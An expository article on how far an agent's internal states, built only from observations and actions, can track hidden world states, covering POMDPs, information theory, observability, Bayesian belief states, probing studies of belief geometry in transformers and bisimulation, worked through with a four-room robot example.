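# Can internal representations built only from sensor observations track the world?

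## World states, observations and internal states

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including animals, robots and many computer programs. An agent receives only sensor readings, such as the pattern of light on a retina or the numbers from a camera chip, and builds its internal states from those readings and whatever it started with. Yet people describe agents as representing the world. They say that a rat has a map of its maze, or that a self-driving car has a model of the road ahead. Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have all asked how far such descriptions can be literally true, usually in their own vocabularies.

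*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot sometimes stays put when it should move, or overshoots a turn. Its sensors are also unreliable, so a corridor can look like a corner and a T-junction like an L-junction. Even with a correct floor plan in memory, the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of the building but unable to tell whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

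### The loop between agent and environment

Most formal work divides time into steps. At step t the environment is in a world state, sₜ, which covers everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's position. The world state produces an observation, oₜ, which is the sensors' output at that step. Several world states can produce the same observation, and with a noisy sensor a single world state can produce different observations. The agent's internal state, mₜ, is the state of its memory. The observation changes the internal state, which determines an action, aₜ. The action and the current world state then determine the next world state, sₜ₊₁, or at least the probability of each possible next state.

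The important step for present purposes is the memory update:

mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The new internal state depends on the old one, the last action and the new observation. The world state is not a direct input, so it can affect the internal state only through the sensors. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a simpler rule with only the previous internal state and the new sensor value as inputs, because in their set-up the previous internal state already determines the action.

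Apply the update over and over and the internal state becomes a function of the agent's history, the full sequence of observations and actions so far:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the representation directly as a function of the history. Under either formulation, if two different worlds produce the same history, an agent that starts with the same memory in both will end up in the same internal state, because its update rule, however sophisticated, has no other input. If the memory update involves chance, the agent will reach each internal state with the same probability in both worlds.

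The standard formal version of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of world states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action, and a reward function R that scores states and actions. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A POMDP drops the simpler model's assumption that the agent always sees the current state. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given an action and the state it led to. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) uses a version without sensor noise, in which each world state has exactly one observation.

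The POMDP framework is old, but researchers still use it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) and Zhu both take it as the natural starting point for defining a world model.

A POMDP describes the whole situation from outside, and its definition doesn't require the agent to know any of that description. How much the agent knows is a separate assumption, and authors differ on it. Kaelbling and colleagues give their agent a complete and correct model of how the world behaves, so it is uncertain only about which state the world is in. They split the agent into a state estimator, which maintains a belief state (a probability distribution over world states, given the history), and a policy, which uses the belief state to pick actions. Zhu's agents may not know which environment they are in, let alone its current state, and have to work out both from the same stream of observations.

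### Tracking and content

An internal state tracks a difference between world states when it reliably varies with that difference. In *What is Evidence?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of light that bounces off a person's shoelaces and hits a rock. The rock ends up in much the same condition whether the laces are tied or untied, so it does not track the difference. Photographic film in the same spot ends up in a different condition, which is why a photograph can serve as evidence. Similarly, a machine that beeps for winning lottery numbers is no use if it also beeps for losing ones.

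The other question is what content an internal state has, meaning how it represents the world as being. A state misrepresents when its content is false of the actual world state. Tracking alone can't account for misrepresentation. Film that fogs in the heat, for example, is only reacting to heat as well as light, so it misrepresents nothing.

Neither tracking nor content requires the other, as an old pendulum clock shows. If the clock has stopped at half past three, its hands no longer vary with the time of day, so they don't track it. They still have the content that it is half past three, which is false for nearly the whole day. The pendulum's metal rod lengthens slightly whenever the room warms up, so its length tracks temperature quite well. But the rod has no content, because no length would be a mistake about the temperature.

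The clock is an easier case in one respect, because clockmakers and the people who read clocks settle what its hands mean. A rat's brain ordinarily has no such reader, and theories of content differ on what else could determine what its internal states mean. Virgo and colleagues in effect give this role to an outside observer. In their account, the observer attributes beliefs about the environment to the agent, and another observer might attribute different ones.

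Researchers often treat the two questions as one, partly because the word "representation" covers both. For this reason, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use the neutral term "internal state" in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They also separate out the weakest sense of representation, in which a state represents anything it statistically depends on. They find that this sense is common in machine learning and works well enough there, but they show that it leaves out misrepresentation. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes at first reaches left for things that are on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But the flip loses no information, so their internal states depend on the scene just as closely as anybody else's, and the error cannot come from a lack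 of tracking.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a neural response can track too many things for tracking alone to determine what it represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Their activity varies with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of surface texture. If varying with something were enough to represent it, the cells would represent all of these. Tracking alone also can't determine which responses are errors. Suppose a brain area responds to human faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces. The statistics are the same whether we say that it mistakes outlets for faces or that it correctly signals "face or outlet" and never makes a mistake.

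Tracking is still important, and it is the part of the problem with well-understood mathematics. That mathematics began when Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, left meaning out. Shannon wrote that messages often refer to things, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one end of a channel a message selected at the other. That problem depends on how many messages were possible and how far the received signal narrows them down.

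### A robot in a ring of four rooms

A very small example is enough to show how this works. Four rooms form a ring, and a robot starts in one of them. Each room is equally likely. At each step the robot can stay where it is or move one room clockwise, from room 1 to room 2 and so on, and from room 4 back to room 1. Its moves never fail. Its only sensor reports the colour of the room it is in, and that sensor never errs. The colours come in two arrangements:

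- In colouring A, room 1 is red and rooms 2, 3 and 4 are white.
- In colouring B, the colours alternate: rooms 1 and 3 are red, rooms 2 and 4 are white.

The robot has the floor plan, colours included, and lacks only its own location. The world state is therefore just the number of the room. (Kaelbling and colleagues use a close relative of colouring A, with four squares in a row, three of which look alike, and moves that go the wrong way one time in ten.)

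A single glance sorts the four rooms into groups that look the same. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition. Colouring A gives the partition {1}, {2, 3, 4}, and colouring B gives {1, 3}, {2, 4}. An internal state that depends only on the current room also partitions the rooms, according to which of them leave the memory in the same condition. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, list every way of partitioning four equally likely states. There are 15, of five kinds:

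| Sizes of the groups | Number of partitions | Information kept (bits) | Example with the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | all rooms look alike |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 0.81 | colouring A |
| 2 + 2 | 3 | 1.00 | colouring B |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 1.50 | rooms 3 and 4 look alike, the others differ |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 2.00 | every room has its own colour |

The third column uses Shannon's measure. One bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Picking out one of four equally likely rooms takes two such choices, so the robot begins 2 bits short of knowing where it is. The general formula for uncertainty, which Shannon called entropy, is

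H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over the possible world states. With four states at probability ¼ each, this comes to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The mutual information between world state and observation is the amount by which the observation reduces this uncertainty on average:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

With colouring A, the robot sees red one time in four, in which case it must be in room 1 and no uncertainty remains. The other three times it sees white, which leaves three equally likely rooms and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so one glance provides, on average, 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 of the 2 bits needed.

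The figure of 0.81 bits is an average over many starts. Seeing red gives the robot the full 2 bits, while seeing white gives only about 0.42. These figures also depend on the starting probabilities. If the robot always began in room 1 and knew it, seeing the same red wall would give it no information.

In colouring B, seeing either colour leaves two possible rooms, so every glance gives exactly 1 bit, which is more than colouring A gives. But only colouring A separates room 1 from room 3, and only colouring B separates room 2 from room 3. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues call partitions like these non-nested, since neither preserves all the distinctions the other makes. The number of bits measures how much an internal state tracks, but not which differences it tracks.

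### Why computation cannot add information

The robot might try to do better by thinking harder about what it has seen. A theorem called the data-processing inequality puts a limit on this. Suppose that the world state S affects the observation O, and that the agent computes its internal state M from O alone, perhaps with some random choices thrown in. Then

I(S; M) ≤ I(S; O)

The internal state carries at most as much information about the world as the observation did. The proof takes only a few lines. One can split the information that O and M jointly carry about S in two ways:

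I(S; O) + I(S; M | O) = I(S; M) + I(S; O | M)

The second term on each side is the information about S that one variable adds once the other is known. Because the agent built M from O, M adds nothing once O is known, so the second term on the left is zero. This leaves I(S; M) = I(S; O) − I(S; O | M). The subtracted term, which is never negative, is the information about S that the agent discarded in going from observation to memory.

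Suppose a robot in colouring A stores "room 1" when it sees red. When it sees white, it picks one of rooms 2, 3 and 4 at random and stores that. Its memory always holds the label of a definite room, and all four labels occur equally often, so the memory has a full 2 bits of variety. It still carries only 0.81 bits about the actual room, because the random choice doesn't depend on which white room the robot is in, though someone who inspected the memory might conclude that the robot knows where it is. Taken literally, the label "room 1" is always true, and each of the other three is false two times in three.

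When states are discrete and the sensor is noiseless, the same limit can be stated in terms of partitions. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues give each agent a sensory filter, which merges some world states before they reach the agent, and a representation, which may merge more but can never separate those the filter has merged. Of the 225 ways to pair one of the 15 partitions as a filter with one as a representation, only 60 satisfy this rule. A robot that has glanced once in colouring A and makes no random choices can only remember the colour or forget it.

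The inequality also applies when the whole history of observations replaces the single observation. The internal state then carries no more information about the world than the history does. Prior knowledge can add to this. If somebody correctly wrote "you will start in room 2" into the robot's memory before switching it on, the robot has information that no observation gave it, and the limit becomes what the history and the initial memory carry together. The floor plan is prior knowledge too. It does not show which room the robot is in, but it lets the robot infer from a red wall that it is in room 1.

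Computation can still make information usable. Baker and colleagues distinguish the information a state carries from the format it comes in. The signals leaving the retina already contain the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but the rest of the brain cannot use it until several further stages have changed its format. Those stages add no information about the animal. The inequality only rules out recovering a distinction that the reading never contained. The robot that has seen one white wall in colouring A cannot tell rooms 2, 3 and 4 apart by reasoning, so it has to move and look again.

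## How a history of observations can reveal a hidden state

One glance in colouring A gives the robot 0.81 of the 2 bits it needs. It can get the rest by moving clockwise and looking again:

| Starting room | First glance | Second glance | Third glance | Room at third glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | white | white | 3 |
| 2 | white | white | white | 4 |
| 3 | white | white | red | 1 |
| 4 | white | red | white | 2 |

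After two glances, red then white means that the robot started in room 1, white then red means room 4, and two whites mean room 2 or 3. Splitting the four starting rooms into groups of one, one and two gives 1.5 bits of information. A third glance distinguishes room 2 from room 3, which brings the total to 2 bits. Because the moves never fail, the robot can work out its current room from its starting room.

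A robot that remembered only the third reading would be back at 0.81 bits, the same as after the first. The gain comes from combining all three readings with knowledge of how the room changed between them. The data-processing inequality still holds, since the history now contains three readings.

Instead of storing every reading, the robot can keep a list of the rooms it might be in. After each glance it crosses off rooms of the wrong colour, and after each move it replaces each remaining room with the next one. If it sees white, white and red, the list shrinks from {1, 2, 3, 4} to {2, 3, 4}, shifts to {3, 4, 1}, shrinks to {3, 4}, shifts to {4, 1} and shrinks to {1}.

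Memory doesn't help a robot that stays in a white room. Every observation is the same as the first, so the robot can rule out only room 1. In colouring B, the robot can't tell room 1 from room 3 even by walking, because it sees the same colours whichever of the two it starts in.

Whether a history is enough to reveal the hidden state therefore depends on how the world changes, what the sensor detects and what the agent does. Control engineers, mathematicians and AI researchers have each worked out conditions under which it is enough, using quite different assumptions.

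### Observability in control theory

In his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied how to reconstruct the unmeasured parts of a machine's state from the measured parts. He defined the state as the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict the system's later behaviour. A system is observable if its outputs over some finite time determine its state.

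Kalman assumed that the state is a list of n numbers, x, and that it changes linearly. Leaving out inputs such as steering, the equations are

xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ  and  yₜ = H xₜ

where y is the sensor reading and F and H are fixed matrices. Take a car that drives at constant velocity along a straight road, with a sensor that reports its position every T seconds. The state consists of the position p and the velocity v. The first reading is p and the second is p + Tv, so the velocity is the difference between the readings divided by T. No instrument measured the velocity, but two positions determine it.

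The general test is to stack the rows H, HF, HF² and so on up to HFⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. For the car with a position sensor, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, T), which are independent, so the rank is 2. If the car has only a speedometer, both rows are (0, 1) and the rank is 1. We can work out how far the car has travelled from its speedometer readings, but not where it started.

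The test can stop after n rows because once a row is a combination of earlier rows, multiplying by F shows that every later row is too. If n readings from a linear system do not determine its state, more readings will not either. Gilbert (1963) wrote that such a system has "dynamic modes of behavior" that measuring its outputs cannot reveal.

The test assumes that the readings are exact and that F, H and any inputs are known, so the inputs' effects can be subtracted. Noise can make a formally observable system hard to observe in practice. If each position reading may be off by a metre, the estimated velocity may be off by 2 metres per second when the readings come a second apart and by 20 metres per second when they come a tenth of a second apart, even though the rank is 2 in both cases.

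Poorly timed measurements can also make a system unobservable. If a camera photographs a pendulum exactly once per full swing, the pendulum appears in the same place every time, so the photographs don't reveal its velocity. Kalman worked out which sampling intervals cause the corresponding problem for controllability, the ability to steer the state with inputs. He linked the two properties by a principle of duality.

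Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, extended the theory to nonlinear systems. In these systems, unlike linear ones, the choice of inputs can affect whether the outputs reveal the state, much as it matters whether the robot walks or stays put.

### Reconstructing a system from one signal

The rank test requires the system's equations. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that a record of one signal from a deterministic system can be enough to reconstruct the space of its states without them.

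Suppose that the states form a smooth space of d dimensions and that a smooth, reversible rule moves the system from each state to the next. A sensor reports a single number y that depends smoothly on the state. Now collect the present reading and 2d earlier ones, spaced a fixed delay τ apart:

(yₜ, yₜ₋τ, yₜ₋₂τ, …, yₜ₋₂dτ)

According to Takens's theorem, different states generically produce different lists of observations, and the mapping between states and lists is smooth in both directions. "Generically" means roughly that the exceptions are special coincidences that a slight change to the signal or the dynamics would remove. The lists then form a copy of the state space, up to a smooth change of coordinates.

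For example, a lamp on the rim of a steadily turning wheel seems only to move up and down when an observer sees the wheel edge-on. The lamp passes most heights twice per turn, once rising and once falling, so one reading usually leaves two possible positions of the wheel. The height a moment earlier determines which is correct. If the observer plots each height against the one a moment before, the points trace a closed loop, with one point for each position of the wheel. The loop is generally an ellipse rather than a circle. It keeps neighboring positions next to each other but distorts the distances between them, and nothing in the plot shows that a wheel produced it.

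The number is 2d + 1 because a d-dimensional surface generally has room to avoid crossing itself in that many dimensions. For example, a curve drawn in a plane can cross itself, and nudging it slightly only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a slight nudge separates the two strands. Fewer readings are often enough, as with the wheel, where d is 1 and two readings suffice.

The theorem is a limited guide to agents because it assumes exact readings and a system that runs by itself, without random disturbances or an agent acting on it. With noisy data, the choice of delay matters because readings too close together are nearly identical and, in a chaotic system, readings too far apart are almost unrelated. Symmetry can also make different states indistinguishable. If a signal repeats every half-turn, as the outline of a two-bladed propeller does, adding more delayed readings never separates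 opposite positions. The theorem guarantees that a copy of the state space exists among the lists of readings, but an agent still needs a long enough record to find it.

### Updating a belief state

When sensors or movements are unreliable, an agent often can't pin down a single state. It can still keep track of how probable each one is. This is the belief state that Kaelbling and colleagues' state estimator maintains. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and then receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives its new belief in each state s′:

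b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum uses the old belief and the transition probabilities T to calculate the probability of being in state s′ after the action. O is the probability of the observation in state s′, so multiplying by it raises the belief in states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

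Suppose that the colour sensor is now right only nine times in ten. The robot starts in colouring A with no idea where it is, sees white, moves clockwise and sees red:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After seeing white | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| After moving clockwise | 0.321 | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| After seeing red | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

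For the last row, the robot multiplies its belief in room 1 by 0.9, the probability of a red reading there, and its belief in each of the other three rooms by 0.1. It then divides each result by their sum, about 0.357, to get the final figures. With a perfect sensor, the same two readings would have made the robot certain that it was in room 1.

For linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a belief that starts as a bell curve stays one, and the Kalman filter updates its centre and spread. In general, a belief state can take a lot of computation because it includes a probability for every world state.

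A belief state is all that the agent needs from its history to act as well as possible. The expected reward of an action is the average of its rewards over the possible states, weighted by the belief. The probability of each next observation also depends on the history only through the belief, and so does the next belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects under every plan, and the agent gains nothing by remembering which one occurred. The best achievable value V of a belief satisfies

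V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(bₐₒ) ]

where bₐₒ is the updated belief and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The equation contains the belief but not the history.

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) proves that, for a wide class of world models, replacing a model's hidden states with Bayesian beliefs about them leaves the probabilities of outcomes unchanged for every sequence of actions. These outcomes can include rewards. The result requires the starting belief to match the actual starting probabilities of the hidden states.

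This assumes that T and O are correct. Suppose the robot has a perfect sensor but is stuck in room 2 with its wheels spinning. It sees white three times, and according to its model it has moved twice in between, so the update makes it certain that it is in room 4. The model then gives red a probability of 1 for the fourth reading. When the robot sees white again, the divisor in Bayes' rule is zero and the update fails. This failure is obvious, but with a noisy sensor the update would always give some answer, and the only sign of a problem would be a run of improbable readings.

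### Where the model comes from

Sometimes an engineer supplies the model, as with the robot's floor plan, and evolution may supply part of an animal's model. Otherwise the agent has to learn the model, and its only evidence is the same stream of observations and actions that it needs the model to interpret.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied an idealised version of this problem, in which someone knows exactly how a linear system's outputs respond to its inputs and wants to recover its internal equations. The responses determine only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable. For systems whose equations don't change over time, all the smallest models that fit the responses are the same up to a change of coordinates. But the real system may have other parts that don't affect the responses, and Kalman asked which of the possibly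 very many models that fit "is the actual system that we are dealing with".

Predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, avoid this question by leaving out hidden states. The agent's state consists of predictions about what it would observe if it took certain actions. In colouring A with a perfect sensor, the probabilities of seeing red after one, two and three clockwise moves are enough to work out all other predictions. A robot that has seen white, moved and seen white again has the state (0.5, 0.5, 0). Someone with the floor plan would say that the robot is equally likely to be in room 3 or room 4, but the robot needs only the predictions.

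The update also needs no hidden states. Let t be a test, meaning a sequence of future actions and observations, and let p(t | h) be the probability of its observations after history h if the agent takes its actions. After action a and observation o,

p(t | h, a, o) = p(a o t | h) ÷ p(a o | h)

Both quantities on the right are predictions that the agent could already make from its old state.

Rosas and colleagues connect this idea to an older one from the study of random processes, which treats two histories as equivalent when they give the same probabilities for all futures under every course of action. The resulting groups of histories are the states of the smallest model that an agent can run using only the past. Rosas and colleagues also show that one can reach this smallest model from any model of the same observations by computing beliefs over its hidden states and merging beliefs that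 give the same predictions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models (2025)* uses the term "belief state" for any summary of a history that predicts the future as well as the full history does, with no mention of world states.

An agent can check predictions more easily than claims about hidden states, because it eventually sees whether the predictions come true. To get the probabilities right, it still needs a world that keeps behaving as it did and enough experience of the relevant actions. For example, a robot that has never moved has no data on what happens after three moves.

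### Belief states inside trained transformers

A system that learns only to predict might form something like a belief state over hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) tested this on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They generated the training data from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. At each step, a hidden state changes at random and emits a visible symbol. The networks received only the symbols and were trained only to predict the next one.

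The main example is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other two with probability 0.075 each. This is like moving around a ring of three rooms with a noisy colour sensor, except that the moves are random rather than chosen.

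An ideal observer who knows these probabilities can use Bayes' rule to compute a belief state for every sequence of symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the points form a fractal pattern of triangles within triangles, which gave the researchers a specific shape to look for.

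The network had four layers and read up to ten symbols at a time. At each position it kept a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer read and added to. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which estimates the belief b from the network's internal numbers a using the formula b ≈ Wa + c. They chose the matrix W and the constants c to minimise the squared error. The probe reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

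A flexible enough probe might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers checked for this. A probe fitted on 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the network's design alone did not produce it.

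Mess3 has a weakness as a test. Its belief states and next-symbol probabilities determine each other by a linear formula, so a network that represented only the next-symbol probabilities would also pass. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An observer who knows where in the cycle the process is can't use the first bit to predict the second, but must remember it to predict the third, so different beliefs can give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The close match to beliefs appeared only when the probe combined the numbers from all layers. The final layer, which only has to predict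 the next symbol, had lost some of the distinctions between beliefs.

The experiment showed that the belief states could be read from the network, but not whether the network used them or how it computed them. It also used tiny worlds, with three to five hidden states. Later work has examined each of these limitations.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a transformer computes beliefs about a hidden state. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier positions at once. In a one-layer network trained on Mess3, the researchers found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, giving older symbols less weight. This only approximates Bayes'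 rule, and it produces a different fractal from that of the true beliefs. The next stage of the network then turns this fractal into one that closely matches the true beliefs.

More training doesn't necessarily make the match perfect. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 networks on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the probe error kept falling. In one network that trained for a hundred times as long, the error eventually rose again and then began to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact Bayesian belief, so it may converge to a close approximation.

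Beliefs about larger worlds can take many more numbers to represent. Five independent hidden variables with three states each have 243 joint states, and a general belief over them takes 242 numbers. But if the variables stay independent given the observations, a separate belief about each is enough, and together these take only 10 numbers. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that networks trained on data from five such factors used about 10 dimensions. When the factors were not quite independent, the networks still began with separate beliefs, which were somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later.

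Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found the same separation in networks trained on the behaviour of two interacting agents (R² of at least 0.992). To test whether the network uses these beliefs, they overwrote the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although this kind of editing failed for some other processes.

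In all of these experiments, the networks had trained on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave ready-made language models long strings of symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The models had to infer both the process and its current state from the string. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states in all six language models, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. Overwriting the belief states shifted the predictions accordingly. However, the models were not ideal observers. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, typically predicted about as well as a simple rule that uses only the last three to five symbols. The team had also selected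 processes that the models could predict well.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote such text while a hidden variable, moving around a ring of eight states, slightly altered its choice of words. A small transformer trained on this text only partly tracked the ideal belief about the variable (R² = 0.49). A second network, trained on text in which the variable jumped between states in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising how each state affects word choice, and only a little from learning how the states follow one another.

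Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind human-written text, so there is no ideal belief to compare a model's representations with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* reports a search for triangle-like patterns and their higher-dimensional counterparts inside a model trained on such text. Only one candidate was supported by both its predictive value and interventions on the network, and the authors call their findings preliminary.

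## What no amount of observation can settle

In colouring B, where red and white rooms alternate, the robot can't tell room 1 from room 3, or room 2 from room 4, however far it walks. Its first reading gives it 1 of the 2 bits it needs to identify its room. Every move takes it to a room of the other colour, so it can predict all its later readings from the first one, and they never give it the second bit.

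World states are indistinguishable when they give the same probabilities of observations under every sequence of actions. This is a stronger condition than looking the same. Rooms 2, 3 and 4 in colouring A look the same, but the robot can tell them apart by walking.

Whether two states are indistinguishable depends on what the agent can sense and do. Suppose room 3 in colouring B has a slippery floor, so attempts to leave it fail one time in ten. A robot that tried to move and saw red twice in a row would know it was in room 3, even though its sensor detects only colour. Giving the robot chalk instead would help less. It could mark a wall and then tell the marked room from the one opposite, but it still wouldn't know whether the marked room was number 1 or number 3 on its floor plan. All the colours would still match if the plan were rotated by 180 degrees, so both readings fit everything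 the robot could ever see.

### Merging states that behave alike

Computer scientists have a systematic way of merging states that behave alike, called bisimulation. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), it comes from work by Milner and Park around 1980 on programs that run at the same time. A bisimulation sorts states into groups so that any two states in the same group meet two conditions:

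- For every action, they give the same probability of each observation.
- For every action and the observation that follows, they give the same probability of moving into each group.

Putting every state in a group of its own always meets both conditions, but it merges nothing. The useful bisimulation is the one with the largest groups. To find it, we can start with all the states in one group and split a group whenever two of its members fail a condition. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a version of this procedure, which is known as partition refinement. For the two colourings it goes as follows:

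| Step | Colouring A | Colouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Split by colour | {1}, {2, 3, 4} | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |
| Split by the group that a move leads to | {1}, {2, 3}, {4} | no change |
| Split the same way again | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | no change |

In colouring A, a move from room 4 leads to a red room, while moves from rooms 2 and 3 lead to white ones, so room 4 separates from the other two. Rooms 2 and 3 then separate because a move from room 2 leads to the group {2, 3}, while a move from room 3 leads to {4}. The three splits match the three glances the robot needed to find its position.

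In colouring B, the splitting stops after the colours. Merging each group into a single state gives a model with two states, red and white, which swap at every move. This model gives exactly the same probabilities of observations as the original four rooms. (An agent might also merge states that it could tell apart, because none of its tasks needs the difference, but that is a separate matter.)

Bisimulation merges only states that are indistinguishable by observation, but it can also keep some indistinguishable states apart. Suppose a sealed box will open in two steps and show a red or a blue card, with equal probability. In state X, a machine puts the card in during the first step. In state Y, it waits until the second. An agent outside sees a closed box and then a card in both cases, so it can never find out which state the world was in. Bisimulation still separates X and Y because they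 lead to states with different chances of showing red at the next step. X leads to "red card inside", where the probability is 1, or "blue card inside", where it is 0. Y leads to "box still empty", where it is ½. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) accordingly describes bisimulation as the strongest of many notions of equivalent behaviour.

The same paper points out that tiny numerical differences can change the groups completely. Suppose the colour sensor errs 10% of the time in rooms 1, 2 and 4 of colouring B and 11% of the time in room 3. No two rooms are now bisimilar, although the robot would need thousands of readings to tell room 1 from room 3 with any confidence. For this reason, researchers also measure how far apart two states are, rather than only testing whether they are bisimilar.

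### One interface, many worlds

Rosas and colleagues apply these ideas to a practical problem. An engineer wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it, and detailed simulations are expensive. The engineer only has to reproduce what the agent can detect. Rosas and colleagues call this the agent's interface. It consists of the probabilities

p(y₀, y₁, …, yₜ | a₀, a₁, …, aₜ)

for every length of time and every sequence of actions a, where the outcomes y are the agent's observations and any rewards. The interface includes no hidden states. It also involves no assumptions about how the agent works or how intelligent it is.

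They define a world model as any process with hidden states that generates these probabilities, and every interface has many such models. In their example, a robot handles a deck of cards but sees only the colour of the top card. It can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck. A complete simulation has a state for every order of the 52 cards, about 8 × 10⁶⁷. But two decks with the same pattern of red and black behave alike for this robot, so a model needs only one state per pattern, about 5 × 10¹⁴. The interface of colouring B is simpler still. A ring of four rooms generates it, as do a ring of a hundred rooms, an endless corridor of alternating colours, and a computer that flips one bit whenever the robot tries to move.

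Two extreme world models exist for every interface. In one, the hidden state is the full history so far. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges who cannot forget anything. In the opposite model, which they call "Sunef the prophet", a single random draw before the first step fixes the outcome for every sequence of actions the agent might take. Since both models generate the same interface, an agent can never learn from its history whether chance operates at every step or operated only once, at the beginning.

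Merging bisimilar states makes a world model smaller without changing the interface, but the result may not be the smallest model possible. In the box example, the state "box still empty" gives red a probability of ½, halfway between "red card inside" and "blue card inside". It matches neither, so bisimulation can't merge it with either. But a model could replace it with an even mixture of the other two.

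In other cases, the mixture that would replace a redundant state needs negative weights. Rosas and colleagues therefore also consider models with quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but can be below zero. If the original model has finitely many states, a known procedure then always finds a smallest version. They know of no general procedure for finding the smallest model with ordinary probabilities. In a model with quasi-probabilities, the observations still have ordinary probabilities, but hidden states can have negative ones. Nobody can simulate such a world by drawing its states at random, and it's hard to say what being in a state with probability −0.2 would mean.

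### The model that an agent could compute

An agent can use one of these models only if it can work out the model's state from its own history. The smallest model that allows this is the one described earlier, which groups histories that give the same predictions for every future course of action. It is called the ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer). A transducer is a machine that takes in actions, produces outcomes and updates its own state.

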